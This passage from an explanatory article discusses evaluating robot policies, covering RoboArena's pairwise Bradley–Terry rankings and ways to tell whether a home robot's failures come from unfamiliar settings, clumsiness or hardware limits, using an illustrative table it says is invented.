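In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) propose standardising the robot and leaving the tasks and places open. Testers at seven academic institutions used the arm and cameras from DROID to compare seven policies in more than 600 pairwise episodes.

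Comparing policies in pairs partly solves the problem of unequal places. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of trials in an easy room and 30% in a hard one, while policy B succeeds in 70% and 10%. A is 20 points better in both rooms. But if one laboratory tests A in the hard room and another tests B in the easy one, B appears 40 points better. When each tester runs both policies in the same room, the room's difficulty affects both and mostly cancels out.

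A standard way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength $\theta$:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

Seven policies form 21 pairs, so 600 episodes average about 29 per pair. The model can also compare policies A and B indirectly, using each one's results against C.

Atreya and colleagues report that their approach ranked policies more accurately than conventional centralised testing. The approach is a good way to find out which of two policies works better across a variety of places, but a buyer can't learn from a ranking whether the best policy works 30% or 95% of the time. What the ranking means also depends on which tasks and places the testers choose, and university laboratories are a convenience sample, just as rented homes are. The same method would work well in homes if several companies agreed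 to run their policies on a common robot.

### What a failure reveals

极客公园 reports two criticisms of Figure's 183 failures. Tony Zhao, a co-founder of Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and that a robot that fails nearly half the time is not reliable. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, argued that the results prove imitation learning does not generalise at all, because a system that generalises should work in a new place every time.

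Ensslen's conclusion doesn't follow from the success rate. A robot that drops one towel in ten would drop them in its own laboratory too, so the drops aren't a failure to generalise. A failure in a new home can come from too little breadth of experience (the robot has never encountered anything like this bed), from poor dexterity (it chooses the right actions but performs them clumsily) or from the hardware (its arm is too short or its fingers slip).

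To separate these causes, the team needs to know how well the robot would do in the same home if it had been trained on data from that home. Black and colleagues trained a control on data from their test rooms to measure this. Having a person operate the same robot remotely also gives a rough idea of what the hardware can do. The figures below are invented.

| Who or what controls the robot | Success |
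|---|---|
| Policy with no data from the home | 56% |
| Same policy, with some of its task data replaced by data from the home | 70% |
| A person operating the robot remotely | 95% |

On these figures, unfamiliarity would account for 14 points of the shortfall, the policy's lack of skill for another 25, and the hardware for at most 5. Training in more homes would be the obvious way to address the unfamiliarity. Improving the policy's skill would require better demonstrations, corrections or practice, which the company could collect anywhere. The split is approximate, because a person may struggle with remote control for reasons that wouldn't affect a policy, such as having no sense of touch. Training in more homes could also improve the policy's skill in familiar ones.

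The test-room control suggested that unfamiliarity barely reduced π0.5's performance. Figure made a comparison that looks similar. With half as much task data, Helix 2.5 achieved a success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes comparable to that of a Helix 02 policy trained on data from the site where it was tested. But the two models had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much unfamiliarity affected Helix 2.5. It may be a better model that would have done much better still with data from those homes.

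The spread of success rates across homes can also help distinguish clumsiness from missing breadth. Clumsiness should cause failures at a similar rate everywhere. If all 30 homes had the same 56% success rate, nearly all of them would record between 4 and 12 successes in 14 trials. Missing breadth should produce a wider spread, with the robot nearly always succeeding in some homes and nearly always failing in others. Hardware limits can have the same effect, since a robot that needs 60 cm to walk past a bed will fail in every bedroom with less space. Having a person operate the robot remotely in the worst few homes would show whether missing breadth or hardware was the cause.

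The robot's ability to recover from mistakes may also hide gaps in its experience. In Figure's video, it misses a toy, changes its angle and tries again, and when making a bed it sometimes steps back or walks round to the other side. A policy that can recover like this can succeed in unfamiliar situations that it initially handles badly. Recording the number of retries as well as the final result would reveal some of these gaps. If the robot needed five attempts at every pillow in one home, it would be useful to collect more data there, even if every trial ended with a made bed.
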